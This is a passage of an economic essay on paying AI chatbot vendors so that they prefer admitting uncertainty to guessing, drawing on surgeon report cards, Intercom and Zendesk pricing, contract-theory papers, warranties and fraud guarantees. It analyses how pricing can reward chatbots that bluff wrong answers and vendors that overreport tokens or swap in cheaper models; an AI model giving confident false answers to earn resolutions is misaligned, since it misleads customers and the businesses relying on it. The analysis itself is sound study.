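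Professional bodies responded by making no-calls useful to doctors. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises doctors to offer patients who receive one genetic counselling, a detailed ultrasound and a diagnostic test, because their risk is higher. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has asked laboratories to report the share of fetal DNA and explain why a test failed. With that number, a doctor can tell whether the problem was the sample or the laboratory.

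The questions a chatbot declines may be unusual in the same way. If the bank's chatbot cannot find the fee for a transfer, the transfer may be unusual, and the customer may need more than a single figure.

### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Insurers, including the public Medicare programme for older Americans, pay for each operation, so a surgeon who turns a patient away loses a fee. Once the death rates were public, a surgeon who accepted a very sick patient risked a worse published rate. The states adjusted the rates for patients' risk, but surgeons can see signs of danger that the adjustment misses.

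Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, 2% of whom would die after surgery, and 10 very sick ones. Of the sick patients, 20% would die with surgery and 40% without it. Operating on all 100 gives the surgeon a death rate of 3.8%. Turning away the sick patients cuts the surgeon's rate to 2%, but four of those patients would die instead of two.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues used national data on Medicare patients at risk of heart surgery to study the report cards' effects. The report cards led doctors and hospitals to select healthier patients. They also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. On balance, care cost more and outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients.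 The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Doctors described the same behaviour. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them.

The report cards counted deaths after surgery but not deaths among patients whom surgeons had turned away. A chatbot's selective error rate similarly leaves out the questions it declines, so a vendor can lower the rate by having the chatbot decline questions it would answer better than the bank's staff.

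Keeping the scores private might reduce the avoidance, but it could also remove the benefit. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites two studies that found both patient selection and quality improvement when report cards were public. New York later tried a narrower remedy for angioplasty, another heart procedure it scores publicly. In 2006 it began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts are failing to pump enough blood, from the published figures. Sripal Bangalore and colleagues found in 2016 that doctors then treated more of these patients with angioplasty and fewer died in hospital, although treatment rates remained lower than in other states.

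### When candour survived

Experts were most reliably candid when the people they annoyed could not easily punish them for it, and when someone else could punish them for holding back. An audited company may want a clean report, but an independent audit committee can protect the auditor, and investors can sue over a missing warning. By contrast, The Weather Channel's viewers could change the channel, and nobody sued over a nine-day forecast. Some sellers voluntarily accept a penalty for being wrong, as fraud-screening firms do when they reimburse shops for bad orders the firms had approved.

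Experts benefited when they could show that their doubt was justified. The share of fetal DNA depends on the sample rather than the laboratory's skill, so a good laboratory can point to a low share to justify its doubt, which a careless one cannot always do. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain has no such proof, and viewers may take the forecast for ignorance.

Admitting doubt was also more useful when it led to a next step. After a no-call, the patient goes on to a diagnostic test, whereas a surgeon's refusal may leave a sick patient with no operation. Anyone scoring the experts also has to follow the cases they declined. Norton and colleagues could work out what a no-call meant only because they traced how those pregnancies ended.

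None of these markets had every safeguard, and the evidence is mostly observational. The main exception is the credence-goods experiment, which found, like the audit research, that liability has more effect than reputation when buyers rarely detect a failure.

### Where AI differs

An auditor gives each client one opinion a year, and most clients never go bankrupt, so it can take decades to learn whether the auditor warns often enough. A bank's chatbot may answer thousands of questions a week. If reviewers check a random 300 of its answers and find 30 errors, the bank knows the error rate is about 10%, give or take three or four points. Weather forecasts are also plentiful, and Bickel and Kim collected them with little more than a spreadsheet program. The drawback of high volume is that most errors will be too small for anyone to sue over.

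Testing AI is also much easier than testing people. A bank can put the same questions to five chatbots, whereas no one can ask five surgeons to operate on the same patient, so a vendor can't look good by choosing easier cases. The bank can also make a chatbot answer the questions it declined, as Zong and colleagues did, to see whether it was right to decline them. It can remove a fee from a test copy of its documents and ask the chatbot about it, as Takoudes and Hamar did when they sent in blood with no fetal DNA. The bank needs to keep changing these questions so that vendors can't prepare for them.

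The greatest difference with AI is that every customer may be talking to a copy of the same expert. One surgeon's mistaken belief harms that surgeon's patients, but other surgeons may know better. If a chatbot has the wrong fee for a common transfer and 10,000 customers ask about it, the bank could face 10,000 errors, which would cost $400,000 at $40 each. Asking a second copy may not help, because it is likely to make the same mistake. Insurers face a similar problem with cyberattacks, where one software flaw can affect many policyholders at once.

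Because customers use copies of the same AI system, one fix can correct an error for all of them. But an update can also change how often the system guesses, as happened across Google's successive Gemini models. An auditor's record over 20 years is some guide to the next audit, whereas an AI vendor can replace the model overnight and keep the same product name. A buyer who relies on a system's good record therefore has to test it again after each update.

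## Paying AI vendors by outcome

Surgeons and laboratories usually earn the same fee whether or not their judgement is right. Most AI vendors similarly charge for access or use, but a few now charge only when their system resolves a customer's query. This outcome-based pricing can give a vendor a reason to be right, but the incentive depends on how the contract defines a resolved query and on what the vendor earns when its system hands a query over to a person.

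In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) examined the public prices of 50 leading AI companies, 14 cloud platforms and nine products with unusual pricing. Only four vendors charged for outcomes, and all four sold customer service. Gupta argues this is because both sides can observe a resolved query and attribute it to the AI, which is much harder with a legal memo or a diagnosis.

### What each kind of price rewards

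The table shows what the vendor earns under four kinds of pricing when the customer asks the bank's chatbot about a transfer fee. The third row assumes that the buyer owes the vendor its fee however the conversation ends. The last row uses the fees for Fin, an AI agent that the customer-service software company Intercom sells.

| Pricing | Right answer | Wrong answer, customer says nothing | Wrong answer, customer asks for a person | Handoff because the system is unsure |
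|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Per token | Price of the text | Price of the text | Price of the text | Price of the text |
| Per conversation | The fee | The fee | The fee | The fee |
| Per resolution | $0.99 | $0.99 | $0 | $0 |

The first three kinds don't directly reward bluffing, but they don't reward accuracy either. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that subscriptions can encourage vendors to save money by lowering quality, and that charging per token (a small chunk of text produced by the model) can encourage wordy answers.

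Per-token pricing does have one advantage for abstention. A vendor that bills for every token can charge for extra work, such as Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, even if the customer sees only "I don't know". A vendor that charges per resolution must pay for that work itself.

Buyers also have trouble checking a bill for tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world and is told "Damascus". The model produced this as two tokens, but the provider could report four, and the user would see the same word. With one small Llama model, a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% while reporting only ways of splitting the text into tokens that the model might plausibly have produced. Under a stricter plausibility test, the gain fell to 0.28%.

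Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport. But it doesn't reward accuracy. If a user asks which city is the oldest, "Damascus" costs the same whether it is right or wrong. "I don't know" costs 50% more, only because it has 12 characters instead of eight.

### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves, and Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the rules. A customer can confirm a resolution by replying with something like "That helped". Intercom also assumes a resolution if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. When a company uses Fin with another firm's helpdesk software, Intercom waits 24 hours before assuming this, according to its *Fin pricing*. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes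 the charge, even in a later billing period.

These rules protect the buyer against errors that customers notice quickly. But suppose Fin wrongly tells the bank's customer that a transfer is free. The customer has no reason to doubt it, says thanks and leaves, and Intercom earns 99 cents. When the fee appears on a statement a month later, the customer may phone the bank or start a new chat. Intercom removes the charge only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so it would keep the first 99 cents. If Fin then resolved the complaint in the new chat, Intercom could charge another 99 cents.

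Some conversations with unhappy customers count as resolutions too. Sher confirms that Intercom charges when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates. It also charges when a customer asks for a person but leaves without giving the details the buyer has set Fin to collect first. Intercom still charges if an employee steps in after Fin's answer, as long as the customer never asked for help. For phone calls, it counts an outcome when the call ends after Fin has given at least one answer.

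Fin's vendor earns nothing when Fin replies that it has no answer and an employee takes over. It also earns nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer stops replying, although it would have earned 99 cents if the customer had stopped replying after an answer. Asking for a missing detail before answering therefore puts the vendor's fee at risk.

Under the earlier formula for fees and penalties, a vendor on these terms has no confidence threshold, because answering always earns at least as much as declining.

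Intercom's customers have complained about assumed resolutions. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on the company's forum, describes 40 support tickets that Fin took part in over four weeks. Intercom's software marked 16 of them as resolved, but bosbeest judged that Fin had solved only seven of those. By that count, the resolution rate was 17.5% instead of 40% (the post says 12.5%, apparently a slip). If Intercom charged for all 16, each real resolution cost $2.26. This is one customer's count of a few tickets, and Fin can fail to solve a problem without saying anything false.

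bosbeest thought that Intercom had already fixed the billing side. At an event on May 21, 2025, the company had announced that it would not charge if an employee replied after Fin. Intercom answered that the announcement was a mistake, and that the charge depended on whether the customer had asked for more help. bosbeest objected that the promise had appeared on a huge slide next to the chief product officer. Intercom apologised and said it was following such feedback as it considered changes to how it measures resolutions.

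bosbeest suspected that Intercom's leaders had feared abuse by buyers. That fear would be reasonable, since under the withdrawn rule a buyer could have avoided every charge by having an employee send a short message after each of Fin's answers. The customer has no such motive, which makes the customer's behaviour a better basis for billing than the buyer's. But a satisfied customer and a misled one often behave in the same way.

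### Which handoffs earn a fee

On March 12, 2026, Intercom changed its billing unit from resolutions to "outcomes". The main addition was the procedure handoff. A Procedure is a multi-step process that the buyer designs, for example to handle a disputed payment. Fin might collect the details, complete some steps and then pass the case to the billing team. If the buyer designed the Procedure to end in that handoff, Intercom now charges $0.99, the same as for a resolution.

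| Why Fin hands over | Fee |
|---|---|
| A step in a Procedure sends the case to a team, an employee or an automated workflow | $0.99 |
| The buyer's instructions for that particular Procedure call for a handoff | $0.99 |
| Fin cannot resolve the question | None |
| The customer asks for a person or shows frustration | None |
| One of the buyer's general escalation rules applies | None |
| A Procedure fails before it finishes | None |

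Intercom attributes the difference between paid and free handoffs to "intentional design", and describes the free ones as a safety net for when Fin has no specific answer. Intercom therefore earns the fee when Fin routes a conversation as planned, not when Fin hands one off because it is unsure.

One possible exception is an instruction, written into a Procedure, that tells Fin to hand over whenever it can't tell which fee applies. Intercom's rules seem to make that handoff billable. But buyers can give the same instruction for free as a general escalation rule, so few would choose to pay for it. The free rule is useful to a cautious buyer, although Intercom loses a possible fee every time Fin follows it.

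The current price list also includes two sales outcomes. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin disqualifies a prospect who doesn't meet the buyer's criteria, and $9.99 when Fin qualifies a prospect and passes them on, for example to a sales call. When Fin is unsure about a prospect, Intercom earns about ten times as much if Fin qualifies them than if it disqualifies them. Neither outcome's definition depends on whether the sales team later agrees.

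Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, told Chargebee, a billing company, that Fin did a lot of valuable work that Intercom did not charge for, such as asking clarifying questions and routing conversations. O'Reilly also said Intercom's costs rise with the number of conversations Fin joins, whether or not it resolves them. An honest "I don't know" therefore costs Intercom money and earns it nothing. In an interview with the payments company Stripe, O'Reilly said "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates".

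Intercom had considered charging for every conversation. In its research, buyers disliked the idea of paying for each interaction while still paying all their human agents. They would probably also object to a fee when the AI is unsure and hands a query to a person, because they would be paying both the vendor and an employee for the same query.

But the price of successful conversations already covers the cost of failed ones. Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations, according to Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee*, so at list price Intercom earns about 75 cents per conversation from resolutions. Charging a flat 75 cents for every conversation would bring in the same amount without rewarding bluffs. The buyer would lose the main attraction of outcome pricing, though, which is paying nothing for a system that resolves nothing.

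### Zendesk, Salesforce and Sierra

Zendesk, a rival of Intercom, adds a check before it charges. Since May 18, 2026, Zendesk has sorted the work of its AI agents into three tiers:

| Tier | What happened | Counts against the buyer's paid allowance? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The AI helped, but a person had to finish | No |
| Contained resolution | The customer asked for nothing more, but the conversation failed Zendesk's check | No |
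| Verified resolution | The customer asked for nothing more, and the conversation passed the check | Yes |

After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent satisfactorily resolved the request. This check should exclude many of the cases that bosbeest complained about, such as a reply that missed the point. It is much less likely to catch a wrong transfer fee, because the conversation would look just like one with the right fee. The checking model would need the bank's list of fees to spot the error. Zendesk also runs the check and earns money when a conversation passes.

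Like Intercom, Zendesk earns nothing from a handoff caused by uncertainty. It already labels assisted escalations on support tickets, so it could charge for them without building a new way to count them. But the label doesn't show whether the AI agent was right to hand over, which a buyer would want to know before paying.

Zendesk's performance reports are less favourable to abstention than its bills. Before May 2026, its automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions, but it now includes contained ones too (Zendesk, *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If 50 of 100 conversations are verified and 15 are contained, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65%. An answer that fails verification now raises the rate, while a handoff still lowers it. A manager whose boss judges the chatbot by this rate therefore has a reason to prefer bad answers to handoffs, even though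 Zendesk charges for neither.

The other two vendors publish less. Gupta reports that Salesforce charges by the conversation for Agentforce, and counts this as outcome pricing but treats it as a borderline case, after a second coder classified it differently. If the fee is the same however a conversation ends, Salesforce earns nothing extra from either a bluff or an accurate answer. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, says it charges for outcomes but publishes no rates, so an outsider cannot calculate whether a handoff costs Sierra money.

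### What the performance guarantees pay for

Intercom offers two guarantees for Fin. The first is a refund for new customers who are not satisfied within 90 days. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), the buyer must have used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and can recover only what it spent on Fin, up to $1 million. Intercom promises to ask no questions, though it can reject requests made in bad faith.

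A buyer who audits Fin's answers during those 90 days could punish bluffing by claiming the refund, which would return the fees for right answers as well as wrong ones. After that, the buyer can no longer do this. The refund, unlike guarantees in some other markets, also doesn't cover losses caused by wrong answers.

The second guarantee pays $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of conversations. It is open to companies in North America and Europe with more than 250,000 conversations a month. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* gives 65% as the resolution rate of human staff, based on the company's own studies.

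This guarantee works against abstention. Every handoff counts as a failure, including the planned ones that earn a fee, while a wrong answer that nobody questions counts as a success. Suppose Intercom measured the rate over 250,000 conversations and Fin reached 64%. Another 2,500 resolutions would bring the rate to 65% and save Intercom $1 million, or $400 each, so Intercom would have a strong reason to make Fin answer questions it had been handing over. Fin's average rate is 76%, so Intercom probably won't face this choice often. But the guarantee encourages buyers to judge a system by how rarely it hands over, and it sets no limit on errors.

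### What contract theory adds

Economists have long studied how to pay someone whose effort the buyer cannot see. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, applied this work to a vendor that promises its best model but can secretly use a cheaper one. The buyer scores each response automatically and pays according to the score. If a response can only pass or fail, the best contract pays nothing for a failure and a fee for a pass, where

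fee ≥ difference in cost between the models / difference in their pass rates

Suppose the better model costs 10 cents per response and passes 80% of the time, while the cheaper one costs 2 cents and passes 70% of the time. The fee must be at least 80 cents to make the better model worthwhile for the vendor. If the cheaper model passed 75% of the time, the fee would have to be at least $1.60. In tests on two sets of programming problems, payments had to be higher for the easier set because the models' pass rates were closer together. Payments rose by about 15% when the buyer knew only a range for the vendor's costs.

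For conversations that another model had scored from 1 to 10, the contracts with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the worst responses, a basic fee for most and a bonus for the best. Saig and colleagues do not treat "I don't know" as a separate result, but a buyer could pay the basic fee for it. If the buyer detected every error, paying $1 for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and 85 cents for a handoff would produce the bank's 85% threshold. Because the contracts never make the vendor pay the buyer, they can't use penalties to reach that threshold with a smaller handoff fee.

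The cost of scoring responses can cancel out the benefit. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which careful work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the vendor 1, and inspecting it costs another 1. The vendor has no reason to be careful unless the buyer inspects the work, but paying for both the work and the inspection leaves the buyer with no gain. The bank has a similar problem if its staff take as long to review an answer as they would to answer the question themselves.

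The proposed solution is to run a cheap check on every response, then a costly inspection only if the result justifies it. The bank's cheap check might be whether the chatbot's answer matches a figure in the fee schedule. Customer silence would be a poor check because it is weak evidence of whether the answer was right.

Saig and colleagues also considered random inspections. In theory, the buyer could inspect very few responses if it promised an enormous payment for each one that passed. They regard this as unrealistic and instead study contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment, as an audit of Fin's answers might lead to a refund.

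A fee for each success can also fail to encourage reliability because buyers can leave. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that if the client stops as soon as one task succeeds, the vendor receives one payment whichever model it uses, so it may prefer cheaper attempts that fail more often. In the paper's coding data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much, so reaching one success with Opus would cost the vendor about 2.8 times as much on average. Intercom's fee for Fin works similarly within a conversation, since Intercom charges once however many answers the customer needs, although an impatient customer may ask for a person after the first bad answer.

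Paying only for a perfect record fails for the opposite reason. If the client leaves after the first failure, the record always ends with a failure, so the vendor never gets paid and has no reason to use the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose paying a fixed sum at the end if the results fit the better model at least as well as they fit the cheaper one. If the better model passes 61% of tasks and the cheaper one 50%, the vendor would get paid if roughly 56% or more of the tasks had passed, whenever the buyer left. In another version, the buyer doesn't need to know either pass rate. The vendor promises an average score, and a running test tracks whether the results fall short. The buyer can set the test so that a vendor who keeps the promise has, say, at most a 5% chance of losing the payment by bad luck. Giving the vendor more protection requires a larger payment.

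None of these papers sets a price for abstention. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets one for escalation, but the AI agent's operator has to pay it, which would discourage handoffs.

The version with a promised average could be adapted to reward good abstention, because it allows scores between pass and fail. If a right answer scores 1 and an error scores 0, a handoff should score 0.85, because its value to the bank ($4) is 85% of the way from that of an error (−$30) to that of a right answer ($10). The table applies these scores to the 100 questions from the earlier example.

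| What the system does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 0.888 |
| Hands off the 20 hardest | 0.938 |
| Hands off all 100 | 0.850 |

If the vendor promised an average of 0.92, only the second system would meet it. The bank would not need a separate minimum for how many questions the system answers, because a system that handed off everything would also fall short. Checking 300 random conversations a month would usually be enough to tell the first two systems apart. Nobody seems to have tried such a contract. A good vendor could still miss the target if the questions became harder.

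The bank would also have to persuade a vendor to accept it. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client has enough bargaining power, alone or with other clients, to set the terms. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that if a few vendors dominate the market, only buyers with enough market power may be able to negotiate payment by outcome. A large bank might manage it, but a small online shop will probably have to choose among vendors' standard price lists.

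## Warranties and sellers who pay for their mistakes

A buyer too small to dictate a contract can still look for a vendor whose warranty compensates buyers for errors. Such a warranty may also help the buyer choose a vendor, because one that expects many errors should be reluctant to offer it.

### What a warranty reveals

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that a warranty can signal reliability, since a promise to pay for failures costs less if the product seldom fails. In 1981, Sanford Grossman extended the argument in a way that, in theory, solves the lemons problem. Suppose three sellers' products fail 1%, 5% and 10% of the time, and buyers can't tell them apart. The 1% seller gains by offering a full warranty. Buyers then know that the other two products fail 7.5% of the time on average, so the 5% seller gains by offering one too. Buyers can then infer that the seller without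 a warranty is the 10% seller.

The payment has to be large enough to stop careless sellers from making the same offer. Per 100 questions, the bank's careful chatbot from the earlier example hands off the 20 hardest and makes 3.2 errors on average, while the careless one answers everything and makes 11.2. The bank would pay up to $200 more for the careful one, plus whatever it expects to receive under the warranty. A careless vendor that copied the offer would have to pay for eight extra errors, so copying fails to pay if

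8 × share of errors detected × payment per error > $200

The payment must exceed $25 if the bank detects every error, and $83 if it detects only 30% of them. At the 30% detection rate, a warranty that covered only the bank's $30 loss would cost the careless vendor $72 but let it charge $200 more.

Some evidence suggests that warranties signal quality in ordinary markets. Joshua Wiener found in 1985 that cars and household appliances with better warranties were more reliable.

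### When the promise is worth little

Buyers can cause failures too. If the bank forgets to give its chatbot the new fee schedule, the chatbot will quote old fees even if its vendor was careful. Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross showed in 1985 that when both sides affect the risk of failure, a full warranty leaves the buyer with too little reason to take care. Sellers respond with partial cover and exclusions. An exclusion for outdated documents would be reasonable, but with an exclusion for any question the documents don't clearly answer, the warranty would no longer cover the cases in which a chatbot is most likely to make up an answer.

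The buyer and vendor also have to agree on what counts as an error. LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations covered the links, not the legal claims attached to them. A vendor can define errors just as narrowly in a warranty, so that it rarely has to pay.

A generous warranty is not evidence of a good product if the seller couldn't afford to honor it. A start-up that would go bankrupt after one bad month, for example, risks little by offering one.

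### Guarantees against online fraud

Online shops already buy automated judgements from vendors that pay for their mistakes. When someone places an order with a stolen card, the real cardholder disputes the charge and the bank reverses it, which is called a chargeback. The shop loses the payment and the goods. Riskified and Signifyd, two fraud-screening companies, use machine learning to approve or decline each order, and they reimburse the shop if an approved order leads to a chargeback for fraud.

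They charge a percentage of the value of the orders they approve. Redo's *Signifyd pricing and what the other fraud guarantee platforms charge* (2026) reports that neither publishes its rate and that Signifyd charges nothing for an order it declines as fraudulent. The payments company Stripe launched a similar guarantee in 2019, with prices starting at 0.4% of each approved transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe Launches Chargeback Protection Service*.

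At that price, a vendor earns 40 cents for approving a $100 order and nothing for declining it. If it approves a fraudulent order, it loses $100. If r is the risk of fraud, approving earns $0.40 − $100r on average, so the vendor should approve only when the risk is below 0.4%, or one in 250. In the terms used for chatbots, its confidence threshold is 99.6%.

The fraud-guarantee vendor earns nothing for declining, but it declines whenever it is not sure enough, because a mistake costs it 250 times its fee. Intercom also earns nothing when Fin hands a question over, but it loses at most a 99-cent fee when Fin is wrong. Mistakes under the fraud guarantee are also likely to be caught, because cardholders have their own money at stake and can see the charge on a statement.

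Riskified's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, shows what the guarantee costs. The last two columns are calculated from its accounts.

| Year | Value of orders reviewed | Revenue | Chargebacks repaid, net | Revenue per $100 reviewed | Chargebacks per $100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $123.1 billion | $297.6 million | $121.8 million | 24 cents | 10 cents |
| 2024 | $141.2 billion | $327.5 million | $131.7 million | 23 cents | 9 cents |
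| 2025 | $155.1 billion | $344.6 million | $143.2 million | 22 cents | 9 cents |

The fee on approved orders is probably somewhat higher than these figures suggest, because the reviewed total includes orders that Riskified declined. Chargebacks consumed 42% of the amount Riskified billed in 2025, up from 40% in 2024, and the company attributes the increase mainly to new merchants. Riskified has lost money every year since it was founded in 2012, including $27.6 million in 2025. The losses seem to come from research, sales and administration rather than from the guarantee, since 52% of revenue was left after chargebacks and the other direct costs of the service, and spending in those three areas exceeded that amount.

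Riskified can price this risk because its mistakes are small, quick to appear and mostly independent of each other. The average order it approves is worth less than $200, more than 90% of chargebacks arise within 90 days, and a large fraud usually hits one merchant or industry. Merchants generally have six months to submit a claim. A chatbot's errors can take much longer to appear, and thousands of them may share one cause.

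Under Stripe's *Chargeback Protection Terms* (2019), a mistake is a chargeback to which the card network has assigned one of a list of fraud codes. A complaint that the goods were defective or never arrived doesn't count. This definition spares both sides an argument about what happened, but the vendor sometimes pays for approving a genuine purchase. In "friendly fraud", shoppers dispute purchases they did make, and Riskified says it is often hard to tell these disputes from real fraud.

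Stripe's terms also forbid merchants from sending it only their riskier orders, which would be adverse selection. If Stripe considers an order too risky, it may still let the merchant proceed, but the merchant then pays no fee and bears any loss. Stripe can also cap its total payments, and CardFellow, which advises businesses on payment processing, put the cap at $25,000 a year. At a fee of 0.4%, a merchant with more than $6.25 million a year in protected sales would pay more for the guarantee than it could recover.

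Sellers without a warranty seem to be doing well in this market, since Riskified lists them among its competitors and says they usually charge less. Grossman's theory predicts that they would struggle, but a large merchant may prefer to carry the risk itself, so a vendor without a guarantee isn't necessarily bad.

### Why merchants demand a minimum approval rate

A vendor that pays for every mistake may become too cautious for its customer. Suppose a shop buys goods for $70 and sells them for $100. Without a guarantee, the shop would gain by accepting any order with a fraud risk below 30%. The vendor rejects orders with a risk above 0.4%, because it bears the whole loss from a bad order and receives a tiny share of the gain from a good one.

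The table shows 1,000 such orders. The risk of fraud is 0.1% for 950 of them, 2% for another 30 and 50% for the last 20. The vendor charges 0.4% and repays $100 for each fraudulent order it approves.

| Orders approved | Vendor's profit | Shop's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | $285 | $28,120 | $28,405 |
| 980 | $237 | $29,008 | $29,245 |
| 1,000 | −$755 | $29,600 | $28,845 |

The vendor would choose the first row. The shop, which no longer bears the cost of fraud, would choose the last. They do best together if the vendor approves 980 orders. A minimum approval rate of 98% would therefore help, with a slightly higher fee to make up the vendor's lost $48.

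Riskified promises minimum approval rates, which it says are typically higher than merchants can achieve on their own. If it misses one, the merchant generally gets a credit on its invoice. The fee depends on the promised rate as well as the merchant's industry, region and history of fraud.

Riskified's 2021 *Prospectus* reports results for the ten largest of the merchants that had shared their figures from before they joined. On average, their revenue was 8% higher after joining, and their fraud costs, including Riskified's fees, were 39% lower. The comparison has no control group, and merchants that were pleased with the service may have been more willing to share their data.

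Signifyd claims approval rates of 98% and 99% for services like its own, and its current product page, *Guaranteed Fraud Protection*, advertises "up to 98%". But it warns merchants about guaranteed minimum approval rates. If criminals suddenly place 40% of orders, a vendor that has promised to approve 99% can keep its promise only by approving almost all the fraud. Signifyd describes ways a vendor might avoid this, such as counting repeated attempts from one account as a single order or leaving out "obvious fraud". It estimates that such adjustments can add ten percentage points to an approval rate.

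The contract's timing can also distort decisions. Signifyd has seen contracts that a vendor breaches only if it misses the target for six months in a row. The vendor could miss it for five months, then approve enough fraudulent orders in the sixth to meet it and keep the customer. Signifyd has a commercial interest in criticising rivals' guarantees, but these incentives are real, and a minimum coverage rate for a chatbot would create them too. Signifyd also points out that during an attack, a shop's approval rate falls while the number of good orders stays about the same. A bank could therefore set its minimum on a fixed set of test questions, so that a week of unusually hard questions wouldn't force the chatbot to guess.

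### Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz tried selling a car that drove itself under narrow conditions and handed control back to the driver outside them. Its Drive Pilot system was Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which means the driver could look away from the road but had to take over when asked. According to Safe Self Drive's *Mercedes Drive Pilot* (2026), the manufacturer accepted liability while the system drove. Drivers remained responsible for their own part, such as responding to a request to take over.

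Drive Pilot went on sale in Germany in 2022. It launched in the United States in late 2023, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Its coverage was very low. Carscoops reports that it worked only up to 37 mph in the United States and, even after an update, only up to 59 mph in Germany. Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh* adds that it couldn't engage in rain or at night, and that American drivers could use it only on some highways in California and Nevada. MBUSA, Mercedes's American arm, told its dealers that a 2025 software update made it available in more situations, including some construction zones.

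In January 2026, Mercedes dropped the system from its updated S-Class. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* says that too few customers found it attractive with so many restrictions, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites high costs and changes of supplier. The replacement works in more places, but the driver is always responsible. But WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system, for speeds up to 81 mph, and testing a driverless one in Abu Dhabi.

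Regulators set some of the limits and the sensors were expensive, so drivers didn't necessarily reject the promise of responsibility. But a guarantee is of little use to someone who can seldom invoke it. Fraud screening succeeded despite a much more severe penalty for errors because the vendors could still approve nearly every order.

### What AI contracts promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sell their models to businesses on broadly similar standard terms. They don't promise that the output is accurate, and they make the customer responsible for checking it. They generally exclude liability for indirect losses and cap their other liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

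Suppose the bank pays a developer $100,000 a year and suffers the $400,000 loss described earlier, from giving 10,000 customers the same wrong fee. The cap would limit its claim to $100,000. It might recover nothing if the developer never promised accuracy, because the wrong answer wouldn't have broken any promise.

The same companies treat copyright very differently. They promise to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, and to pay the resulting damages or settlement. Microsoft made this promise for its Copilot assistants in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar ones by the end of that year. Google's and Microsoft's standard agreements also exempt this obligation from the usual liability cap. The promises have conditions, and typically exclude customers who switch off safety filters or deliberately try to copy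 protected work.

### Why copyright and not accuracy?

One explanation is that a developer cannot predict how much harm a wrong answer will do. A false statement about a drug dose is harmless in a pub quiz but could kill a hospital patient. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that AI providers may resist liability because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems and so face risks they cannot quantify. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users divide the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have clarified who is liable when there is no contract.

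But a contract can solve much of this problem by fixing the payment in advance. A vendor that owes $40 for each wrong answer about transfer fees doesn't need to know what the customer did with the answer. Gabison and Xian also present an argument for making providers pay. Economists often want to put liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, and users may be unable to find or fix a defect in an AI system.

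The frequency of errors seems a better explanation. Copyright owners have mostly sued developers and not their customers, so the promise to defend customers has probably cost developers little so far. Wrong answers, however, happen every day. Even the bank's careful chatbot makes 3.2 errors per 100 questions, so paying the bank $40 for each error would cost an average of $1.28 per question. Intercom charges less than that for a resolution, and a developer that sells only the underlying text probably earns a few cents per question.

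A copyright promise also has a clearer trigger, because it takes effect when an outsider makes a legal claim. The developer would be defending its training methods in court anyway, and one successful defence can protect all its customers. With an accuracy warranty, the buyer would both report most of the errors and receive the money, and the two sides would have to settle thousands of small disputes about what was true.

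### Software that does carry a guarantee

Some software companies pay for wrong answers when the task is narrow. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, promises to pay any penalty and interest that the tax authorities charge because of a calculation error. H&R Block makes a similar promise for its tax software, up to $10,000. Neither promise covers mistakes in the information a customer enters. Tax rules are public, the authorities decide whether a return is wrong, and penalties are usually modest, so the companies can estimate their costs.

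The companies first offered these guarantees for programs that follow fixed rules. Both have since added AI chatbots. When Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked the chatbots 16 tax questions in 2024, TurboTax's first answers were wrong or irrelevant more than half the time. Intuit's guarantee refers to calculations, so it probably doesn't cover bad advice from the chatbot.

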